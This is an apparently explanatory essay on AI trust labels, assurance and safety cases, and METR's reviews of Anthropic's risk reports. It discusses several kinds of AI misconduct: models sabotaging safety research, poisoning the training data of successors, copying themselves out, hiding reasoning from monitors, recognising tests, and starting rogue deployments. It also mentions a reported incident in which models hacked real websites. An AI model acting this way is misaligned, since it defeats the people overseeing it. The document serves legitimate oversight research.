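Researchers have run experiments because individual cases don't show how often people misread a mark. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each AI and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then learned about a certification label and rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

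| | Before the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

All four increases are statistically significant and small to medium in size. Their Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference relative to how much the ratings varied, is between 0.27 and 0.51. People still trusted a labelled AI with a serious decision (a medical diagnosis, a job or a loan) less than they trusted an unlabelled one with a low-stakes choice.

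The design probably exaggerates the effect. No control group gave a second rating without seeing a label. Between the two ratings, participants answered questions about how important the label's criteria were and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Many would have guessed from these questions what the researchers were interested in. Participants also rated only descriptions of AI systems and never had to rely on an actual system.

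Scharowski and colleagues used the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss mark with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running, but the label doesn't state how often the AI is right. Some of the 12 people the team interviewed separately noticed this. One wanted a criterion showing that an AI had been correct 99% of the time and not just 80%. Some thought a label without such a measure could lead to "blind trust".

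A patient might reasonably trust a diagnostic system more because it protects medical records. But if the patient also assumes its diagnoses are more accurate, the label has misled them. The survey measured trust with a single question, so it can't distinguish trust in the system's privacy from trust in its accuracy.

Of the 12 interviewees, 11 understood the security criterion as officially defined, 9 did so for data protection and 8 for reliability, but only 2 did for "fair user interaction". One interviewee admitted to often not reading such text. Twelve people are too few for reliable percentages, but the gap between 11 and 2 is large enough to suggest that evaluators should either define words like "fair" on the mark itself or avoid them.

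However, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally didn't affect people's trust in an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood those seals least. An experiment with 436 people, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*, also found that an AI seal had no effect on trust, while explanations of how the AI worked improved people's understanding of it.

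By contrast, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports that certification labels increase AI adoption by increasing trust. The results may differ partly because of how the experiments presented the labels. Scharowski and colleagues made the label impossible to miss, but people may barely notice it in everyday use. Trust in the issuer probably matters too, since a seal from an unknown body gives people no new reason to believe what it certifies.

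A seal can also reduce trust. *Why So Skeptical?* reports an online experiment with 757 people in which consumers who were sceptical of a web seal trusted the provider less, felt less protected and were more likely to suspect manipulation.

Experience with a product may eventually matter more than its safety mark. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a study of 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects diminished after they had used the system. That is reassuring for mistakes users can see, but they can't see a leak of private data or a safeguard that only fails against a skilled attacker. For those risks, the first impression from a mark might last much longer.

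None of this shows whether people trust labelled systems by the right amount, which is the most important question. A label that adds nine points of trust to good and bad products alike helps sellers but doesn't help buyers tell the products apart. To test this, researchers would need to vary both the AI's quality and whether it has a label, then check whether the label helps people choose the better AI. People's behaviour also may not match the trust they report. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that manages investments, asks in its subtitle whether formal verification might be irrelevant to users' trust yet decisive for how they invest.

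### Seals, grades and detailed labels on connected devices

Experiments on labels for internet-connected devices, such as cameras and thermostats, are closer to the choice AI evaluators face because they compare different kinds of label. *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay* (Shane Johnson, John Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly pick between products that differ in price, features and label, so that researchers can estimate how much each difference is worth to buyers. The labels included a simple seal of approval, a graded label and one that listed security information.

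Participants were significantly more likely to choose a device with any kind of label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They would usually pay the most for better features, but with two of the labels they would pay as much for security.

The exception is the most useful result for AI evaluators. Unlike a graded label, a seal can't warn people away from a poor product, because a product that fails just doesn't get one, and most products without a seal have never been tested. If Larkspur's rival has no badge, a shopkeeper doesn't know whether it failed the test or never took it.

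Johnson and colleagues also asked participants how they would use the labels, and the answers didn't suggest a false sense of security. This is evidence against the worry that any simple mark will make people careless. But these are survey answers, and people with a false sense of security are unlikely to report having one.

More detailed labels can work fairly well too. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?*, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) showed 1,371 people individual facts from a proposed privacy and security label. Participants generally recognised the facts meant to indicate higher risk, such as a device's maker selling their data. Their willingness to buy didn't always match the risk they saw, sometimes because a safer option seemed less convenient.

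Ordinary buyers can understand specific facts if the facts are simple enough. They need no training to interpret "Your data will be sold", but they would need some for "Six usable replies in 400 requests, with standard filters on". An evaluator who wants the public to understand that result would have to restate it in plainer terms.

### NIST's binary label with the details behind it

A May 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity directed NIST to work out what a security label for consumer devices should look like. NIST's *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) Products* (2022) recommended a *binary label*, an ungraded label for any product that meets a baseline of security requirements. The label would also carry a QR code or web address linking to further details.

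A mark with a scannable code is a compromise between a seal and a detailed report. A shopper in a hurry can look for the mark, and one who wants to know more can scan the code. NIST also wanted the organisation running a labelling scheme to teach consumers what the label does and doesn't mean, including that a labelled product is not guaranteed to be secure. NIST set out criteria for such schemes but didn't propose to run one itself.

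NIST's design depends on people knowing when they need the second layer. A parent who buys a baby camera may be content with the baseline. A company that puts the same camera in a laboratory should read the details, but might assume that the mark covers its needs. The AI cases suggest that readers often stop at the first layer, even though METR's definition was right beside its chart and the HireVue audit was available on request.

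An AI evaluator who copies NIST's approach should therefore put the most important limits on the first layer. If the invented Standard X existed, Larkspur's mark could read "Larkspur 3.1: meets Standard X for phishing requests in English", with a code that links to the 400 requests, the six failures and the result's expiry date. The mark would still be short enough for a product page. A buyer who never scans the code would at least know that the test covered phishing requests in English, and a Spanish-speaking buyer would have a reason to scan it.

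A binary label also needs a baseline worth meeting. For connected devices, NIST was able to list what almost any product should do, such as accept secure software updates, but AI evaluators still have no such shared list.

### Would expert readers do better?

Most of these experiments studied ordinary consumers. A bank's security officer, an insurer or a regulator has more knowledge, more time and a stronger reason to read the results correctly, and can call the evaluator with questions. Experts should therefore gain more from a detailed report than the public does, and we can infer little about how they would use a label from its effect on consumers' trust.

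Some findings probably carry over. The practitioners interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked labels for AI models because labels were simpler than other kinds of report. Their trust depended heavily on the credibility of the label's issuer, as it did for Wischnewski and colleagues' participants. Lay people and experts also seem to want similar things. In one comparison summarised by OwnYourAI, both groups wanted mandatory certification for high-risk AI, specific to the context of use, with real-world testing and frequent checks.

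Experts can also rely on a mark too much. In the Grenfell case, contractors and building control officers trusted certificates for products used in their own trade. In AI, many expert readers know a lot about machine learning but little about the harness behind a particular score. A biologist may be no better at reading a report on hacking tests than a careful layperson.

An experiment with professional buyers could settle much of this. Researchers could give each of several hundred procurement officers one of three documents about the same product: a seal, a scoped attestation, or a seal with its limits printed on it. They would then ask the officers factual questions, such as whether the evaluator had tested requests in Spanish and whether the result applied to the next version. The experiment should include some bad products, so that researchers could see which document led officers to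 reject them.

Evaluators can test their own wording without waiting for that study. They can show a draft to five people outside the team, ask each to write down what the evaluator tested and what they would now be willing to do with the system, and rewrite any sentence that at least two of them misread.

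## Can an assurance case join narrow findings into an overall judgement?

A bank's security officer may fully understand a scoped attestation and still not know whether to use the product, because the evaluator checked one thing and the decision depends on many others, including how the bank will use it. An *assurance case*, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whoever writes one has to explain how the separate findings lead to the overall judgement, so that others can check each step for errors.

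### A small case for one chatbot

Suppose the bank wants to use Larkspur 3.1 for the help chat on its public website. Its fraud team worries that criminals will use the chat to write phishing emails in the bank's own style. The team decides that the bank can tolerate an average of ten usable emails a month. The assurance case might look like this:

| Part | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| **Top claim** | Over the next six months, the chat will give criminals an average of at most ten usable phishing emails a month. |
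| **Context** | The chat runs Larkspur 3.1 with its standard filters, accepts only English, and starts a new conversation after every reply. |
| **Sub-claim A** | Criminals will send the chat at most 300 requests for phishing emails a month. |
| **Sub-claim B** | Larkspur complies with at most 3.2% of requests like the evaluator's. |
| **Sub-claim C** | Criminals' requests will work no better than the evaluator's did. |
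| **Evidence** | For A, the logs of a two-month trial. For B, the scoped attestation: six usable emails in 400 requests, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 3.2%. For C, a fraud specialist's comparison of the 400 requests with those in the logs. |
| **Argument** | 3.2% of 300 is 9.6, which is less than ten. |

The scoped attestation serves as evidence for sub-claim B. The evaluator doesn't have to decide how many phishing emails are tolerable or guess how many criminals will try the chat. The bank is better placed to do both, so it signs the top claim.

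The case also needs *defeaters*, which are reasons it might be wrong. Some contradict a claim directly, as when the fraud team traces 40 phishing emails to the chat in one month. Others cast doubt on the evidence, for example if the evaluator's reviewers overlooked some usable emails. A third kind is a reason the evidence might not support the claim, even if it is accurate. For example, the trial logs may be a poor guide to how many criminals will use the chat once it is well known. The bank could address this by counting the requests every week and closing the chat if they exceed the limit.

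### How one failed assumption spreads

Two months later, customers complain about having to start again after every reply, so the bank lets them continue a conversation. Criminals can now reword a request after a refusal. The attestation is still true, but sub-claim C no longer holds, so the 3.2% figure can't be applied to the live chat. The top claim is now unsupported, though nobody has shown that it is false. If a new test found that Larkspur complies with 10% of requests when people keep arguing, the bank should expect up to 30 usable emails a month.

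The bank can trace this failure because the evaluator wrote that the test didn't cover longer conversations or reworded requests. If the evidence for sub-claim B had been a "Certified Safe AI" badge, nobody could have told whether the change to the chat mattered.

Small doubts also add up. If the bank is 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims, it can be at least 85% confident that all three are true, because three doubts of 5% come to at most 15%. With 20 independent sub-claims at 95% each, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. A large case therefore needs very strong evidence for each sub-claim, or several separate arguments for the same conclusion. Separate arguments help much less if they share an assumption.

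### From oil platforms to the Nimrod

Assurance cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. Operators had to show that they had identified and controlled the major hazards on their own installations, and a regulator examined their reasoning. During the 1990s, Tim Kelly at the University of York developed a way to draw such arguments as diagrams, making it easier to see which evidence supports which claim.

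A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

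Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method, but he recommended shorter documents and a new name, "risk cases", to make authors think about what could go wrong.

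In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that the safety case method itself invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe will notice the reassuring evidence first. Leveson wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. She also complained that most papers on safety cases explained how to write them and hardly any examined whether they worked.

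Supporters have tried to build that search into the method. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon University proposed *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), in which case authors list the defeaters and become more confident only as they eliminate them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets the demanding standard that authors should be able to say no credible new information would change the decision. They must record the doubts that remain, and they can build a case for the opposite conclusion to see how well it stands up.

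These replies to Leveson are good but incomplete. Authors can't list a defeater that hasn't occurred to them, and those under pressure to approve a product may choose defeaters they can easily answer, so someone with no stake in the approval has to add to the list. Independence alone isn't enough, since BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ.

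### Safety cases for AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. They describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might be able to, but outside measures such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe, but it wouldn't.
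- **Deference:** AI advisers that have proved credible judge the system to be safe.

An inability argument is the easiest to support with scoped attestations, because evaluators have the most experience testing capability. But it fails once models become capable enough to cause the harm in question. Developers must then rely more on arguments that the model is trustworthy, and evaluators have much less guidance on how to test that. Clymer and colleagues also want someone to write a risk case against the system, so that decision-makers hear both sides, as in a trial.

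Britain's AI Security Institute has helped to develop more detailed templates. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides one for an inability argument about hacking. The developer first claims that a model doesn't add an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer then divides that risk into scenarios with particular attackers and targets, chooses tasks that stand in for the hard parts of each scenario, and shows that the model fails at them.

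Model M's pass could supply some of that evidence, but a developer who used it would also have to address a defeater, the evaluator's remark that successes were still rising at the token limit.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines a control argument for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside its developer's company and might try to smuggle out data. A red team of testers plays the part of a hostile model and tries to get past the company's safeguards. The result supports the top claim only if the red team was at least as good at evading the safeguards as the real agent would be, and if the safeguards work as well in practice as they did in the test.

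Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much confidence such a case deserves. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, they applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about hacking. They found numerical confidence hard to justify, but trying to estimate it helped improve the case.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, whose "low" rating dominated the press coverage, contains one of the most detailed real examples of an assurance case. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable internal model. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

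Anthropic asks whether a model with a lot of access inside an organisation might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that lead to great harm later. It considers eight pathways to such harm. For example, a model could secretly do poor work on safety research, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself to outside computers or interfere with decisions in a major government.

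The argument depends on two distinctions. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it exists, and otherwise *unknown*. It is *pervasive* if it affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are, in slightly simplified wording:

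| Claim | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. | Allows Anthropic to treat a lack of warning signs as evidence |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | Limits the harm from problems already seen |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | Makes the worst problem improbable |
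| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment is low. | Limits the harm from problems that tests may have missed |
| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. | Reduces the harm further |
| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. | Provides a weaker second defence against the worst problem |
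| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient. | Allows Anthropic to concentrate on eight pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. | Allows Anthropic to concentrate on misalignment that arises by accident |

Anthropic adds up the risk from three sources: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each source, the risk is the product of three factors:

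risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Known misalignment certainly exists, so the argument there depends on the harm being small and on Anthropic preventing much of it. For pervasive misalignment, nearly all the reassurance comes from it being unlikely to exist. If a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody had noticed, Anthropic could hardly rely on noticing in time to prevent the harm, which is why Claim 6 is worded only as "somewhat likely".

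The first claim matters most because many of the others would fail if it were false, as Anthropic acknowledges. For instance, Anthropic has seen no signs of severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, but that is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden the signs.

Invented numbers show how far such a failure could spread. Suppose the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1%, and Anthropic would fail to prevent half of the resulting harm. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. If models were good at hiding misalignment, both factors would be worse. A 10% chance with 90% of the harm unprevented gives 9%, which is 18 times as high. Treating the two factors as separate safety margins would then badly understate the risk.

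Claim 5 shows how a long argument can depend on one easily missed condition, in this case that each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. For many threats, Anthropic reasons that a harmful model would need several attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic is watching, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and could then step in. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 10% chance of detection, Anthropic would catch at least one about 96% of the time. But if the model made all its attempts in the same blind spot, making more of them would not raise the chance of detection.

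### Does the argument support "low"?

Anthropic concluded that its claims would support a "very low" rating for accidental misalignment through the eight pathways. It thought they probably supported the same rating for the overall risk, but it chose "low".

That last opinion is hard to reconcile with Claim 8. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the total can't be lower than that. He would have leaned towards "medium". He also doubts that anybody has strictly defined the difference between these ratings. The bank's limit of ten emails a month doesn't have this problem, because people who disagree about whether the bank has met it can count the emails.

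Anthropic lists four limitations, all in effect defeaters. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Finally, when Anthropic published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute, which bear on Claim 2.

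Mowshowitz adds a defeater from Anthropic's record. Models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one of its evaluations, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The models did not need any special skill at hiding to go unnoticed, so Anthropic could miss a problem even if Claim 1 is true.

His objection to Claim 7 resembles Leveson's charge of confirmation bias. Anthropic chose eight pathways, thought hard about each and found reasons not to worry. This is little evidence about a ninth pathway that nobody considered. A fairer test would be to ask outsiders for new pathways and see how well Anthropic's existing defences work against them.

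The structure of the case helped make these criticisms possible. Mowshowitz could accept Claim 3, reject Claim 6 and explain what follows, which he couldn't have done with only a rating of "low". But he also became slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. Developers who publish a weak case should expect this reaction, which Anthropic would have avoided by using a seal instead.

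### What METR agreed with, from October 2025 to October 2026

Between October 2025 and October 2026, four of METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk ended in agreement that the risk was low or very low, but for quite different reasons.

The first concerned a trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". They made three main claims about Claude Opus 4:

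- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded 16 claims on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It found at least one significant problem with five of the 16, but no problem serious enough to overturn the risk report's conclusion. It judged the evidence for the most important parts of the argument rigorous enough to support that conclusion.

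METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might be able to act on a misaligned thought without writing it down, just as a person can follow a habit without thinking about it. Tests that rely on reading the model's reasoning would then miss the problem. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

The review also led Anthropic to correct a factual claim that this disagreement depended on. Anthropic had told METR that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide suspicious thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published.

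In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said that METR had disagreed on some details but agreed with the conclusion that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low. This was a fair summary of the first review, but it would have described the later ones poorly.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time, it thought several sub-claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried mainly that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more.

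METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is real evidence, but it came from outside Anthropic's argument and couldn't have informed the decision to release the model. Relying on it is also a milder version of the reasoning that Haddon-Cave criticised. A few weeks without a major incident are reassuring about common problems, but not about rare ones or about a model that would wait for a better opportunity to misbehave.

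### Right answer, inadequate evidence

METR made the clearest distinction in May 2026, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how people used the model.

METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

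METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on this evidence. But it had since run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish it. Anthropic then proposed changes to the report. In an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

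This result is more reassuring to a company deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 than to a regulator. The company mainly cares whether the conclusion is true, but the regulator also needs to know whether Anthropic can recognise a dangerous model when it builds one. The review contained bad news on that second question, because Anthropic would have had little reason to notice if its conclusion had been wrong.

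### Agreement that depends on limited capabilities

The October 2026 review covered the eight claims on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

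METR accepted what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. Anthropic also cites limited capabilities, for example to support Claim 4, but it relies heavily on evidence that its models are well aligned and that it would catch them if they weren't. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

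An agreement based on limited capabilities no longer holds when capabilities improve. If the safeguards had persuaded METR, readers could have hoped that a "low" rating would still apply to the next model, at least for a while. Instead, they should have expected to need a new assessment for each substantially stronger model, but Anthropic planned to publish a Risk Report only every three to six months.

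METR found Anthropic's evidence good enough in 2025 but rejected some of it as inadequate in 2026, while its view of the overall risk hardly changed. Summarising each of the four reviews as "METR agrees" would have hidden the change in how it judged the evidence. The arguments covered different models and topics, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic became less rigorous. It could also mean that more capable models need stronger evidence, which would be a problem for every developer.

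A short summary can separate a conclusion from the argument for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz did this in ten words when he headed his section on the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". With a few more words, he could have added that METR's agreement depended on limited capabilities.

The same care was necessary in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative for METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

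Evaluators who review an assurance case should therefore state separately whether they believe its conclusion and whether the developer's evidence establishes it. If they believe the conclusion for some other reason, they should give that reason and say what would invalidate it.

### Should evaluators produce evidence first?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are far too high-level and imprecise for anybody to cleanly verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She thinks auditing such claims would be premature because researchers don't yet have settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

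She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Companies should publish much more of their own evidence too. She expects three benefits:

- **Competitors could learn from each other.** Companies struggle to share technical details privately, so public reports are their main source on how rivals handle problems such as monitoring.
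- **Outside scientists could take part.** They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- **Readers could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

Anthropic's claims mostly support her complaint about precision. Claim 2, that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", contains no number, so it is hard to think of anything short of a disaster that would refute it. Some of the sub-claims are much narrower but no easier to disprove. In one, Anthropic considers only reversible threats from internal use, excludes a particular kind of deliberate underperformance, and concludes that it is "likely" to mitigate the harm. Anthropic carefully defines what that claim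 covers, but not how often mitigation could fail before the claim would be false.

The objection is weaker against the narrower claims lower in the argument. METR could check Anthropic's count of the survey answers, which was wrong. METR's question about training pressure also had a factual answer, which Anthropic revised after looking into it. Evaluators can verify facts like these now, without waiting for a settled science of loss-of-control risk, and a company's argument helps them find the facts that matter. The supporting claims are therefore worth checking even when the top claim is too vague to certify.

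Cotra's approach has a clear advantage when the company has overlooked something. Evaluators working through the company's list of claims will tend to look where the company has already looked, while investigators with their own hypotheses might find a pathway missing from that list. Her proposal is also one of the better answers to Leveson, because nobody in such an investigation has the task of showing that the system is safe.

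However, evidence alone doesn't determine a decision. In the 2025 review, METR complained that Anthropic hadn't spelled out which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. A large collection of findings without an argument would have the same fault. Somebody has to decide whether a disturbing test result is a reason to stop a release, and others can challenge that decision more easily if the reasoning is written down.

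Even a thorough investigation leaves readers taking some things on trust. Cotra gives the example of METR's report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which included an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

Her objection matters more for some claims than for others. The bank can define a usable phishing email, count the requests and set a limit, so it can write a complete assurance case for its chat today. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for the risk that a model escapes human control. Evaluators of that risk can publish scoped findings and a provisional argument that marks each untested assumption. Investigators could then use the marked assumptions as a list of what to study next.

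## Can readers rely on a statement when the evidence is secret?

METR's assessment of research automation at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gives its main conclusions in full, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers must therefore take much of the reasoning behind this careful, detailed statement on trust.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

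The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

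The first estimate requires less trust than the second because readers can see roughly how much METR's choices affect it. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The second estimate, the 80% figure, is a judgement about causes that METR calls substantially uncertain, and readers can't repeat it without seeing what METR saw.

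Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers of such a table learn that a piece of evidence exists and mattered, but not what it showed. METR says the table and other descriptions in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, and warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret.

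METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Readers who get only the conclusion therefore lose more than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because they might have interpreted it differently and disagreed.

METR's companion review found that risk from Anthropic's July models was low and that the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a reader who hears only the first finding would not know that Anthropic might have missed its own warning.

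The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

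Anthropic's public wording had the same fault as a pass mark, because it showed whether the threshold was met but not by what margin. Outsiders learned about the margin only because METR had read the private version and could publish a comparison. Readers can therefore learn more from even a heavily redacted outside report than from the company's own statement.

### The terms behind a published statement

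When readers can't inspect the evidence, the terms of the engagement become part of what they have to go on.

A company veto is the worst term for readers. If a company can block bad findings, the published ones will look better than the full set, and readers can't infer anything from silence. OpenAI had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. In its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Editing rights like these are milder than a veto because METR could refuse to sign something false, but readers still can't tell which sentences Anthropic softened. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, while METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days.

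A redaction right lets the company remove facts but not rewrite the conclusion. This is an improvement, but a broad redaction right can have some of the same effect as a veto. If an evaluator has to delete every figure behind an alarming conclusion, only an unsupported assertion remains, and the company can easily dispute it.

Evaluators can limit this damage with a *redaction statement*, a note on what the company removed before publication and whether the conclusions depended on it. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published in October 2026, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. If METR had lacked that right, readers of the November assessment might have assumed the published evidence was all METR had.

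Whether the evaluator was paid also matters. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

Companies may also be able to withdraw before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust.

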